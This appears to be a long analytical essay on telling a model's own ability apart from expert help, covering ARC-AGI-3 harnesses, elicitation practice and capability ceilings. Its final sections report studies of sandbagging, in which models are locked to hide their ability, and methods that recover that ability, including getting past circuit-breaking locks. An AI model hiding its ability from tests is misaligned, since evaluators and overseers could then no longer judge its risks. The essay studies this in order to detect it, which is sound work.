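| Designer adds 30 bits about situations found only in the test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Designer adds 30 bits that training would have taught | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three versions do the task equally well. In the second, the score drops to a quarter because the designer has dealt with most of the surprises in advance. Less intuitively, the score does not drop in the third, because the added knowledge only saves the system some practice, and the formula counts priors and experience in the same units. Chollet's measure therefore depends less on how much an expert contributed than on whether the expert's knowledge left the system anything to adapt to.

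Nobody can calculate these scores for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) proposes a computable substitute that estimates how unfamiliar a task is by comparing programs, but it only works for tasks whose solutions can be written in a special programming language. Chollet presents his formula mainly as a way of thinking. For practical comparisons, he recommends choosing systems with similar priors and seeing which needs less experience to reach the same skill level.

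### Ten picks from 64 outputs

Chollet's formula has no separate term for an operator, but we could count an operator's help as information too. Selection is the easiest kind of help to count. Choosing one of 64 outputs supplies at most 6 bits, since 2^6 = 64, and less if the choice is predictable. An operator who keeps the first output half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other 63 supplies about 4 bits per pick on average. Ten picks supply at most 60 bits, which is less than an eight-character password takes up as plain text.

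That seems to favour the model. If ten rounds of picking end in a ten-page proof, the operator cannot have slipped the proof in through the picks. Almost all of it must have come from the model. (The limit covers only the picks. An operator who also types "try induction" has opened another channel.)

Yet 60 bits can make the difference between success and failure. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and at each step the model generates 64 possible continuations, only one of which leads towards a solution. An operator who recognises the right continuation will succeed every time, while someone who picks at random will succeed less than once in a billion billion attempts. In general, picking from 64 outputs can multiply the chance of success by up to 64, and ten such picks by up to 2^60. This is also why best-of-many scores can look inflated.

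Another reason bits are a poor measure of difficulty is that a hint with few bits can help more than a brief with many. One example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A solver can try arrangements for hours. The useful hint is "look at the colours". Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other, which makes the covering impossible. An operator who picks this hint from a list of 64 supplies 6 bits and nearly solves the problem. A 3,000-word brief about the size of the board, the history of dominoes and the format of the answer would contain thousands of bits and leave the problem as hard as it was.

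Chollet's measure handles the useless brief well, because it counts only information that is relevant to the solution. But it undercounts short hints that save a great deal of work, because H measures the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. Suppose a system must factor a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. Telling it one of the primes counts as almost no information, because a very short program could find that prime by trying every possible divisor, even though the program would take longer to finish than the sun will last. Chollet notes that the definition could include computation or time, but he leaves them out.

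Testing the model without the operator's hint is more informative than measuring the hint's length. If the success rate hardly changes, the hint was useful but not necessary. If the success rate falls to zero, or the model takes a thousand times as long, the original success depended heavily on the hint, even if it contained only a few bits.

### People need briefs too

Competent people depend on others too. Surgeons had teachers, accountants need their clients' papers, and mathematicians get ideas from colleagues. A model's dependence on experts may therefore not count against it. Lampinen's experiment shows how misleading a comparison can be when the people get a briefing and the model doesn't.

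This worry is smaller when the brief only supplies information that the model has no way to work out. The café's model has to be told who holds the keys and what the owner cares about, such as giving students their evenings off before exams. A new human manager would need to be told the same things, so needing them is no sign of missing ability. But if the model needs every brief to explain how to solve the problem, it does lack ability, just as a person who needed that for every job would still be a trainee.

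Sceptics can also reply more directly that people can start on new tasks without task-specific help. Chollet writes that a typical person can solve most of the original ARC puzzles with no training. The later test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people and a set of 135 games. *ARC-AGI-3* compares its official test conditions to those of a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

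The reply is sound but incomplete, because these tests favour people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", though GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest that the tests are no longer hard for AI. Chollet built the original puzzles around knowledge that he takes to be close to innate, such as how objects behave, how to count small numbers, and simple geometry. That is a fair choice for measuring human-like intelligence, but it means that people start with the right priors. They do much worse when a task goes against those priors. Chollet cites a study in which people were very good at finding short routes through a set of points, but did worse than a simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route.

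People need a lot of task-specific teaching for most skilled work, but the teaching eventually ends. A trained surgeon can operate on her next patient without her teacher present, and she will probably learn a related operation faster than she learned the first. We can look for the same pattern in a model.

### Whether success carries over

People who disagree about whether an expert revealed a model's ability or supplied the solution can check whether success carries over to new tasks without more expert work and, if it doesn't, how fast the expert effort per task falls. If the expert only revealed an ability, a good prompt or harness should keep working on new tasks, but if the expert supplied the solution, the model should need the expert again each time.

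In practice, the expert would first prepare the system on development tasks, with as much effort as they like. The evaluator would then freeze the model, the harness, the prompts and any rules for choosing between outputs, and run the system on held-out tasks with nobody helping. Where it failed, the expert could step in, and the evaluator would record how many hours the expert needed to reach a fixed standard. Suppose the first such task takes 10 hours. If each later task takes half as long as the one before, twenty tasks take just under 20 hours, nearly all of them on the first five. If every task takes 10 hours instead, the total is 200.

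The hours could also fall because the expert has learned how to write schedules after working on ten cafés. To check this, the evaluator can give the saved prompts to a second expert who has not seen the earlier tasks. If the second expert needs as long as the first one did at the start, the improvement came mostly from what the first expert learned.

There is little evidence of this kind so far, and it is mixed. The news site The Decoder reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The success clearly did not carry over, though this is only one pair of games.

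Expert effort may also fall because models take over the expert's work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that revising the harness automatically clearly helped on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested the idea more strictly. In each of 27 separate lines of development, a model wrote a complete harness, played five development games through it, and revised all of the code twice. Scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and a strong harness did not guarantee that the next revision would work on other games or even keep existing abilities. So models can sometimes do the harness designer's job, but not yet reliably, at least with only two revisions.

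Evaluators can undercount expert effort if they count only demonstrations. *System-One RSI* (2026) presents a method for training real-time agents without demonstrations from human experts. But people still have to describe how the task is structured, which actions are available and which changes matter, and a new environment can require new prompts or control rules.

The new tasks also have to differ from the old ones by as much as the claim implies. A chess program can handle positions nobody has seen before, but it can't play card games. Chollet calls the ability to handle new cases within a known task local generalization. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee, and extreme generalization covers entirely new kinds of task. A system that generalizes only locally may be very useful, but its success is weak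 evidence of general capability.

Some cases remain undecided even then, because it can be hard to tell whether a task is new. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a task may be unfamiliar to the user and still closely resemble material in the model's training data. If the developer keeps that data private, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model adapted to the task or relied on what it had memorized.

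One-off achievements are even harder to interpret. If an expert and a model solve one famous problem together and nobody tries the same approach on another, the result doesn't show whether the approach works more generally. Eurisko's two tournament wins are somewhat better evidence because the organisers changed the rules in between, but Lenat was the expert both times.

Briefing time that stays flat can also be misleading. An excellent accountant might never need less briefing, because every new client brings new papers. The fair comparison is with the time it takes to brief a competent person on the same job.

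The hardest case to judge is a model that needs thirty seconds of an expert's time on every task and fails without it. It uses very little of the expert's time, but its success depends entirely on that help. Whether this success is evidence of general capability then depends largely on who else could give the hint. If the hint is always "check your work", any user can learn to type it, or a designer can build it into the harness. If it is "look at the colours" on one problem and something quite different on the next, the model still needs someone who can see what matters in each problem.

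## Knowledge built into the harness: the ARC-AGI-3 results

A designer who knows what the tasks look like can build much more into a harness than a generic instruction like "check your work", and the score then partly measures what the designer knew. ARC-AGI-3 is useful for judging how much this matters, because many teams have run the same models on the same games with very different harnesses.

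### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, so the player has to plan routes that will make the ghosts hold switches open. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught.

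ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. It calls this set semi-private because the games could leak, since the models run on their owners' servers. It keeps the other 55 for its prize competition.

The score for each level depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The maximum score for a level is 115%. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 6, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and never clears the fourth scores 6/21, or about 29%.

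This rule does not count reasoning or tool calls. A model can therefore write its own copy of a game and try thousands of moves in it before making one that counts, and several harnesses use this. ARC Prize has also revised the scoring since the launch in March 2026. When Fox and colleagues rescored one harness's published runs under the current rules, the result rose from 36.1% to 39.0%, so small differences between old and new scores mean little.

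### Two kinds of overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways to fit a system to the test. In task-specific overfitting, the designer knows which games the system will play. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. In domain-specific overfitting, the designer prepares the system for this kind of game in general, by training the model on imitations of such games or by writing strategies into the harness. Private games prevent only the first kind, because a designer who has never seen them can still write a strategy such as "find out what each key does, then look for something that resembles a goal".

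ARC Prize therefore keeps two leaderboards. The official one is meant to measure the model's intelligence rather than the intelligence people put into a harness. At launch, ARC Prize tested every model on it with the same short prompt and no tools, and none scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games. The second, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, accepts specialised harnesses and mostly lists self-reported scores. By the end of July 2026, three teams had reported scores of 99% or more there on the public games. ARC Prize warns against treating such scores as progress towards general intelligence, and illustrates this with its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3%.

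This separation may not last. ARC Prize expects the most general harness ideas to end up inside commercial models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Users first prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, and companies later trained models to do it. Models may therefore stop needing a designer's help within a year.

### TR87 and BP35

ARC Prize supports its policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers could not see while building. The paper reports extreme differences between the two groups of games and gives one pair of results as an example. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Fox's team at Duke University. On BP35 it scored 0% both ways. The paper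 concludes that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't.

TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers built the harness for. Unless the Duke team had seen it in some other way, both games were new to the designers, and the harness transferred to one and failed on the other. The pair therefore doesn't support the common reading, also found in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that the harness succeeded on a known game and its success did not carry over to an unfamiliar one.

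A simpler explanation is that BP35 is harder. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports scores on both games for two newer models, each tested with four setups. The eight scores ranged from 0.6% to 8.8% on BP35 and from 0% to 100% on TR87. Most harnesses score poorly on BP35, whether or not their designers have seen the game, while scores on TR87 depend heavily on the setup.

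The Duke team's entry on the community leaderboard also suggests that its harness transferred fairly well. The entry averaged 50.2% over the 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on all three development games, it would have averaged (25 × 50.2 − 300) / 22, or about 43%, on the other 22. This assumes that the entry used the same harness and that the team had tuned it only on those three games. The score is also self-reported.

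ARC Prize could settle the matter by publishing each harness's average gain on the three development games and on the other 22, adjusted for difficulty. Its conclusion may be right. Even good transfer from the three games to the other 22 would not show that a harness helps outside ARC.

### Forgetting between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the official harness understated the ability of its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. With those changes, it also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. Sol's official leaderboard score comes from different games, so it isn't comparable to the 38.3%.

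The first setting retains the model's private reasoning, which the official harness discarded after each of Sol's moves. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The second setting is compaction, which replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary. The official harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 frames fit within that limit.

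OpenAI's argument is reasonable, although the company has an obvious interest in higher scores. It trains its models to work with both settings and uses those settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepts the argument. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Comparisons between companies are less even because their settings differ, but he accepts this if the settings and costs are reported.

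ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only what it writes in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own tools for managing long conversations, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

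| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Astra scored far higher with the Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, each score comes from a single run, so the small differences within the right-hand column are probably noise, but the gap between the columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

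With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did slightly better, reaching 100% with the Adapter in results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

Neither harness contains advice on how to play. We can also check this by changing the model and leaving the help in place. The human-replay harness would score 100% with any model, because it already contains the moves. Retained reasoning and compaction, which stop the harness from deleting the model's own work, raised Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, so these settings don't contain the solutions.

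*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this explanation with an artificial task in which a model sees a fact early on and needs it much later. When the harness dropped old messages but the model could look the fact up again, a small OpenAI model succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it could not, it succeeded in 15, slightly worse than guessing among the ten options. A small Anthropic model went from 200 successes to none. ARC-AGI-3 has many facts that a model cannot look up again, such as what a key did forty moves ago or why the player abandoned a plan.

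Lencevicius also changed the ARC harness one part at a time and ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. The average score was 9.2% with the Standard harness and 63.1% when the harness summarised old messages instead of dropping them. It fell to 36.3% without the sentence that invites the model to keep notes, then rose to 71.8% with the full Adapter. Summaries improved the score in all four games, but the other differences are less reliable. Each average counts only one run per game, and two runs of the same game in the same setup scored 58% and 18%. If a different run of that game had counted in the setup without the note-keeping sentence, the average there would have been 49.7%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the two harnesses were already known to differ widely.

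ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That view has some merit, since deciding what to write down is a real skill. But no human tester had to play with her reasoning erased after every move and only her notes to rely on. The Adapter's conditions seem closer to what people had, so they seem better suited to testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

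Knowing about the two settings is also a form of expertise. A programmer who builds a product on Sol without knowing about them will get a much weaker player than one who knows. But the programmer needs to learn about them only once, whatever the task, and OpenAI could turn them on for everyone.

A model can have plenty of game knowledge even if its harness has none. Companies can train models on imitations of the games, and no rule about harnesses would reveal it. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours while solving one, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The public ARC-AGI-3 games were online well before Astra's test, so domain-specific training can't be ruled out for Astra either.

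The public and private games differ in difficulty, so comparing scores on them does not settle this. ARC Prize's account of the difference has also changed. The April paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

### What the designer had to know

Many harnesses fall between a recording of the solution and a general memory setting, and these are harder to classify. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides a harness's work into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, how the loop runs, which actions it can take, what the system stores, and how it checks results. The Provider Adapter mainly changes the context and storage. The specialised ARC harnesses also give the model new ways to observe, act and check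 results, and these additions are usually the parts that draw on the designer's knowledge of the games.

Fox and colleagues describe several of these harnesses in enough detail for readers to consider what each designer had to know. WorldModeler uses a prompt of about 600 lines to have the model write a Python simulator of the game and keep it up to date. It also has separate agents for preparing frames and analysing animations. Schema has a tool that checks the model's simulator against past moves, and Schema also uses the simulator to search for plans. PRO-LONG, the Duke team's later harness, has a prompt of about 30 lines. It records every move and the resulting board in one file, which the model can search with code.

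| What the harness supplies | Example | What the designer had to know |
|---|---|---|
| The moves | Human-replay harness | How to win each public game |
| A method of play | WorldModeler's prompt, Schema's search | That the games have stable rules a program can imitate |
| Help with reading the screen | WorldModeler's frame and animation agents | What the frames look like |
| A complete record | PRO-LONG's log | That an early move may matter much later |
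| Retained reasoning and summaries | Provider Adapter | Nothing about the games |

The categories can overlap. For example, Tufa Labs' harness, The Duck, carries a structured note from turn to turn, with headings for the world, the goal, the actions and open questions. The note is storage, but its headings also indicate what kinds of things the model should work out.

The knowledge in the second and third rows may help less than one would expect. On the public games, GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with WorldModeler, which includes hundreds of lines about how to investigate a game, and 41.2% with PRO-LONG, which uses a log file and needed far fewer tokens. With Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4%, against 39.0% for Arcgentica, which divides the work among agents called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the added knowledge, because the harnesses differ in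 several ways, and some scores come from only one playthrough per game.

The log itself made a clearer difference. Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agent without the log and found gains of 15.7 to 21.0 points across three models. The agent without the log could still write its own notes, and often did, but notes leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time. The log also raised scores in NetHack, a dungeon game that is probably covered in the models' training data, to as much as 2.2 times those of the agent without it. NetHack is still a game, but this result is better evidence of a general improvement than another ARC score would be.

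PRO-LONG would not count as a general setting under Chollet's rule, even though it contains hardly anything about the games, because its designers developed an earlier version for ARC-AGI-3. The rule covers a feature's origin as well as its content. Origin is easier to check, and it can reveal a problem that checking content alone would miss. If a company tried fifty general settings on the public games and kept the best, it would be fitting its system to the test without writing anything about the games. For a claim about general capability, though, running the unchanged harness on other kinds of task is a more direct check.

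### Harnesses on games nobody had seen

The prize competition comes closer to such a check, because entrants submit a finished system that then plays private games. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Entrants must use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and run them without internet access. ARC Prize describes the team's earlier winning entry, The Duck, as a small model that plays by writing and running Python, much as the Duke harness does.

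A team prepared a system specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and it did well on games the team had never seen. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that harness performance doesn't carry over to unseen games. Some of the preparation may be in the model's training, so we can't attribute the whole result to the harness. But the result supports ARC Prize's decision to keep such systems off the official leaderboard. If preparing for a type of game works this well on new games of that type, a high score from a prepared system is little evidence of how it would handle anything else.

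Adding more to a good harness may not help much. Lencevicius mentions a competitor who added one layer at a time to a harness based on The Duck. Almost every layer left the score at or below where it started, within the variation between runs.

### Models as harness designers

Astra no longer needs instructions for playing these games, but it does need a harness that preserves its memory. Weaker models still gain a lot from specialised tools. If they could make those tools themselves, the human designer would matter less for them too.

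*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* tests this on Terminal-Bench. A model repeatedly tried a harness on 45 programming tasks, studied the failures and revised the harness. The researchers used 10 more tasks to pick the best version, then tested it on 34 held-out ones. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. The paper attributes this to overfitting, which may be part of the reason. But in a separate experiment that revised and tested the harness on the same tasks, the average single-attempt success rate rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement to lose. The paper also suggests that a basic prompt and a command line are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

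The ARC-AGI-3 games left more room for improvement. The same researchers started with a strong visual harness called VISTA, switched off its ability to update its memory, and measured how models scored when they could change parts of the harness during play. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3% with the fixed harness, 59.3% when it could update only the memory, and 77.5% when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2% under the same three conditions. Terra's score on the game TR87 rose from 11.8% to 100%. ARC Prize had used that game less than a year earlier to show how much a handcrafted harness could help a model.

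A tool that a model writes after exploring a game is much better evidence of the model's ability than one a designer wrote beforehand, because the model had to discover what the tool should do. However, the models' tools only had to work on the game they were written for.

Other self-revising systems have done less well so far. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that can store memories, write reusable skills and rewrite its own prompt. The agent's entry on the community leaderboard scored 20.5% on the public games in June, a month before hand-designed harnesses passed 99%. The entries may well have used different models, so the gap may not be due only to who designed the harness.

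*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human designers more directly. It gave each of 11 agents six hours to write a coding harness from scratch, with no internet access and only Python's standard library. Three models then used each harness to write code for graphics processors and to fix bugs in an existing program. Claude Code scored 0.438 on the same tasks. Only one of the new harnesses, written by Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, at 0.468.

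That margin is very small. Opus 5.5's harness did worse than Claude Code at writing code for graphics processors, 0.447 against 0.507, and came out ahead because it succeeded in three of the six bug-fixing runs instead of two. With one fewer success, it would have scored about 0.40 and lost. It is still remarkable that a model can come this close in six hours to a product a company has refined over many months. But Opus 5.5 did the work while running inside Claude Code, so even this harness depended partly on human design.

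## Estimating the best a model can do with expert elicitation

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. Underrating a model does little harm in puzzle games but matters a great deal when the task is breaking into computers. Risk assessors try to estimate a model's ceiling, the highest performance anyone could plausibly get from it, because someone else may find the prompt or tool the tester missed.

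Past tests of hacking ability have missed much of what models could do. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory-error task, and Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the harness. On another hacking test, InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation.

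In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives two more reasons to estimate the best a model can do. First, anyone who obtains the model itself, through a public release, theft or a job at the company, can train it further. Second, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the specific tasks in a test but keeps most of its dangerous ability, and active elicitation makes this harder.

The best performance a model can reach depends on whose elicitation efforts are considered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A model that is safe when a lone amateur uses it may therefore be dangerous when a well-funded team does.

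### Prompts and the luck of the best one

Writing a better prompt is the easiest form of elicitation and usually the weakest. The prompt can tell the model to plan, split a task into parts or check its work. Because a prompt can also contain the solution, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability only if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. For example, an evaluator testing translation from French may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary.

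Trying many prompts and keeping the best score also inflates the result by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and measures each on about 280 questions, which gives a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 30 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the best prompt will seem to score about 56%. With 1,000 prompts, which an automatic search can easily try, the inflation is nearly 10 points.

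If all prompts are equally good, with an expected score of 50% on either model, an evaluator who tries 30 prompts on a new model and one on an old model could report a six-point improvement where none exists. Retesting the winning prompt on held-out tasks corrects this, because its expected score there is 50% again. Prompts usually differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead will remain after the retest.

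### Tools and the failures worth fixing

Giving a model tools can improve its performance more than rewording the prompt can. With a command line, for example, a model can run its own code and check whether an attack works. But tools can also contain the designer's knowledge of the task, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did, so an evaluator has to decide which failures to fix and which to count against the model.

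METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. The harness may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse or submit an answer without checking it. The evaluator fixes these even during the final test.
- Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to fix these on development tasks, but counts any that remain in the final test.
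- Tradeoffs have a remedy that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, while one that checks less may make mistakes on a short one. The evaluator can treat these either way, but has to decide before the final test.

The guidelines also limit how much expertise can enter through the fixes. A bad habit counts as spurious only if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it. Missing facts, such as today's date or how the tools work, count as spurious if the same text in every prompt would supply them. Needing a different hint for each task counts as a real failure.

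This is a sensible line for judging the model's own ability, though METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested its categories. Because a criminal who knows the subject could supply the hints, a risk assessor may also want a score that includes them, which would measure what the model and the criminal can do together.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each of 20 independent attempts. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. The system can be credited with that 88% success rate if a program can identify a successful attempt, for instance by checking whether the attack gained access to the target machine. If a security expert has to read all 20 answers to find the good one, the result depends partly on her skill.

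The calculation also assumes a 10% chance of success on every problem. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others has the same average, but giving it 20 attempts at each problem won't raise its score. Evaluators therefore need success rates for individual tasks as well as the overall average.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much it helps models to have their answers graded during a run. They gave six models tasks from five tests and allowed up to 999 submissions in each run. In one condition the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer, while in the other it also graded the answer, and the run ended once the model got it right. Repeated submission helped on all five tests. The grading mattered most on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a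 set of expert questions from many subjects.

The graded score is easier to defend for programming than for the exam. Programmers can often write tests that catch a faulty answer, but people who ask a model an expert question rarely have an automatic grader to check the answer. On the exam, the grader supplied knowledge that most users would lack. McFadyen and colleagues did remove the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying each option in turn.

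Longer attempts can also help. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its hacking suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The longest tasks run out of tokens first, so a tight budget makes a model look worst on the tasks that matter most. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest hacking task that the best models could do with 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

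Extra tokens made little difference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because, according to AISI, they help most where a model can check its own work. Operators need money but not expertise to use a larger token budget, so more people will be able to get the performance that extra tokens add as prices fall.

### Recovering a hidden ability

Further training, or fine-tuning, is usually the strongest elicitation method, but a model that improves after training on worked examples may have just learned the ability rather than already had it. To tell these cases apart, researchers build models with a known hidden ability and test which methods recover it.

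Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the strong performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn little from a one-letter answer. Training on one subject often also restored performance on subjects that had a different password.

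The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model outperformed its teacher but stayed below its own hidden level of performance. This is a problem for testing very capable models, since human experts might also be weaker than the model they are teaching.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model generates answers, a grader marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in criticising faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Evaluators who can grade good work but not produce it can therefore still bring out hidden ability, but only if the model sometimes succeeds by itself.

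Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran the experiment as a contest between two teams. Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test. The red team prepared five models, two of them locked, and the blue team had to find those two without knowing how the red team had made them. The blue team spent 160 hours working with prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified one model correctly. After another 80 hours, when it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

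Prompting misled the blue team because even irrelevant prompts, including Bible verses, sometimes raised the scores of models with no hidden ability. Training on a single demonstration from the relevant test worked much better. It restored the full performance of both locked models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing.

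A large gain from one demonstration is good evidence that the model already had most of the ability, because one demonstration cannot contain the answers to a hundred unrelated questions. Noughts and crosses is an exception in the same study, because the computer opponent always replied in the same way and a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. Scores rose to nearly 100% in most cases, including for models that had never hidden anything.

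Even on other tests, training sometimes did more than remove the lock. One locked model gained about 35 points on a hacking test from training but only 13 from the password. Two unlocked models gained 10 points each on other tests. Part of these gains may be luck, as with picking the best of 30 prompts, because the blue team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test. Gains in unlocked models were false alarms for the blue team, which was trying to catch sandbagging. They still matter to a risk assessor, because an attacker could also train the model on one example.

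A more recent method edits the model's internal state while it runs. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, found that the early layers of a locked model encode whether to answer badly, and that a later layer uses this signal in selecting an answer. They overwrote the signal at a single layer between the two. This worked in 28 of 33 runs, on models locked by a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy.

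The edit failed at every layer on models locked by circuit breaking, a kind of retraining that scrambles the internal state across many layers. Tan and colleagues report that older ways of steering a model's internal activity also largely failed on such models in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). Tan and colleagues got past this lock by saving the internal traces that the password leaves and inserting them into runs without it.

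| Method | Hidden ability recovered | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (Taylor and colleagues) | Unreliable | Ideas for prompts |
| One good demonstration (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Often most of it, except on multiple-choice questions | Someone or something that can do the task |
| One good demonstration (Taylor and colleagues) | All of it, in both locked models | The same, for the test in question |
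| Reinforcement learning (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Most of it in programming and code criticism, less in mathematics | A reliable grader and some early successes |
| Overwriting one layer (Tan and colleagues) | Median of 96% for three kinds of lock, failure on circuit breaking | Examples of the model in both its honest and locked states |
| Inserting the password's traces (Tan and colleagues) | All of it, including on circuit breaking | A password to record |

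The rates in the table are not directly comparable, since the models and tasks differ. The last two methods also had an advantage, because the researchers already knew how to make the model answer honestly. An outside tester who doesn't know what unlocks a model would have to find out first. Tan and colleagues found, though, that the exact wording of the password mattered surprisingly little, which may make the search easier.

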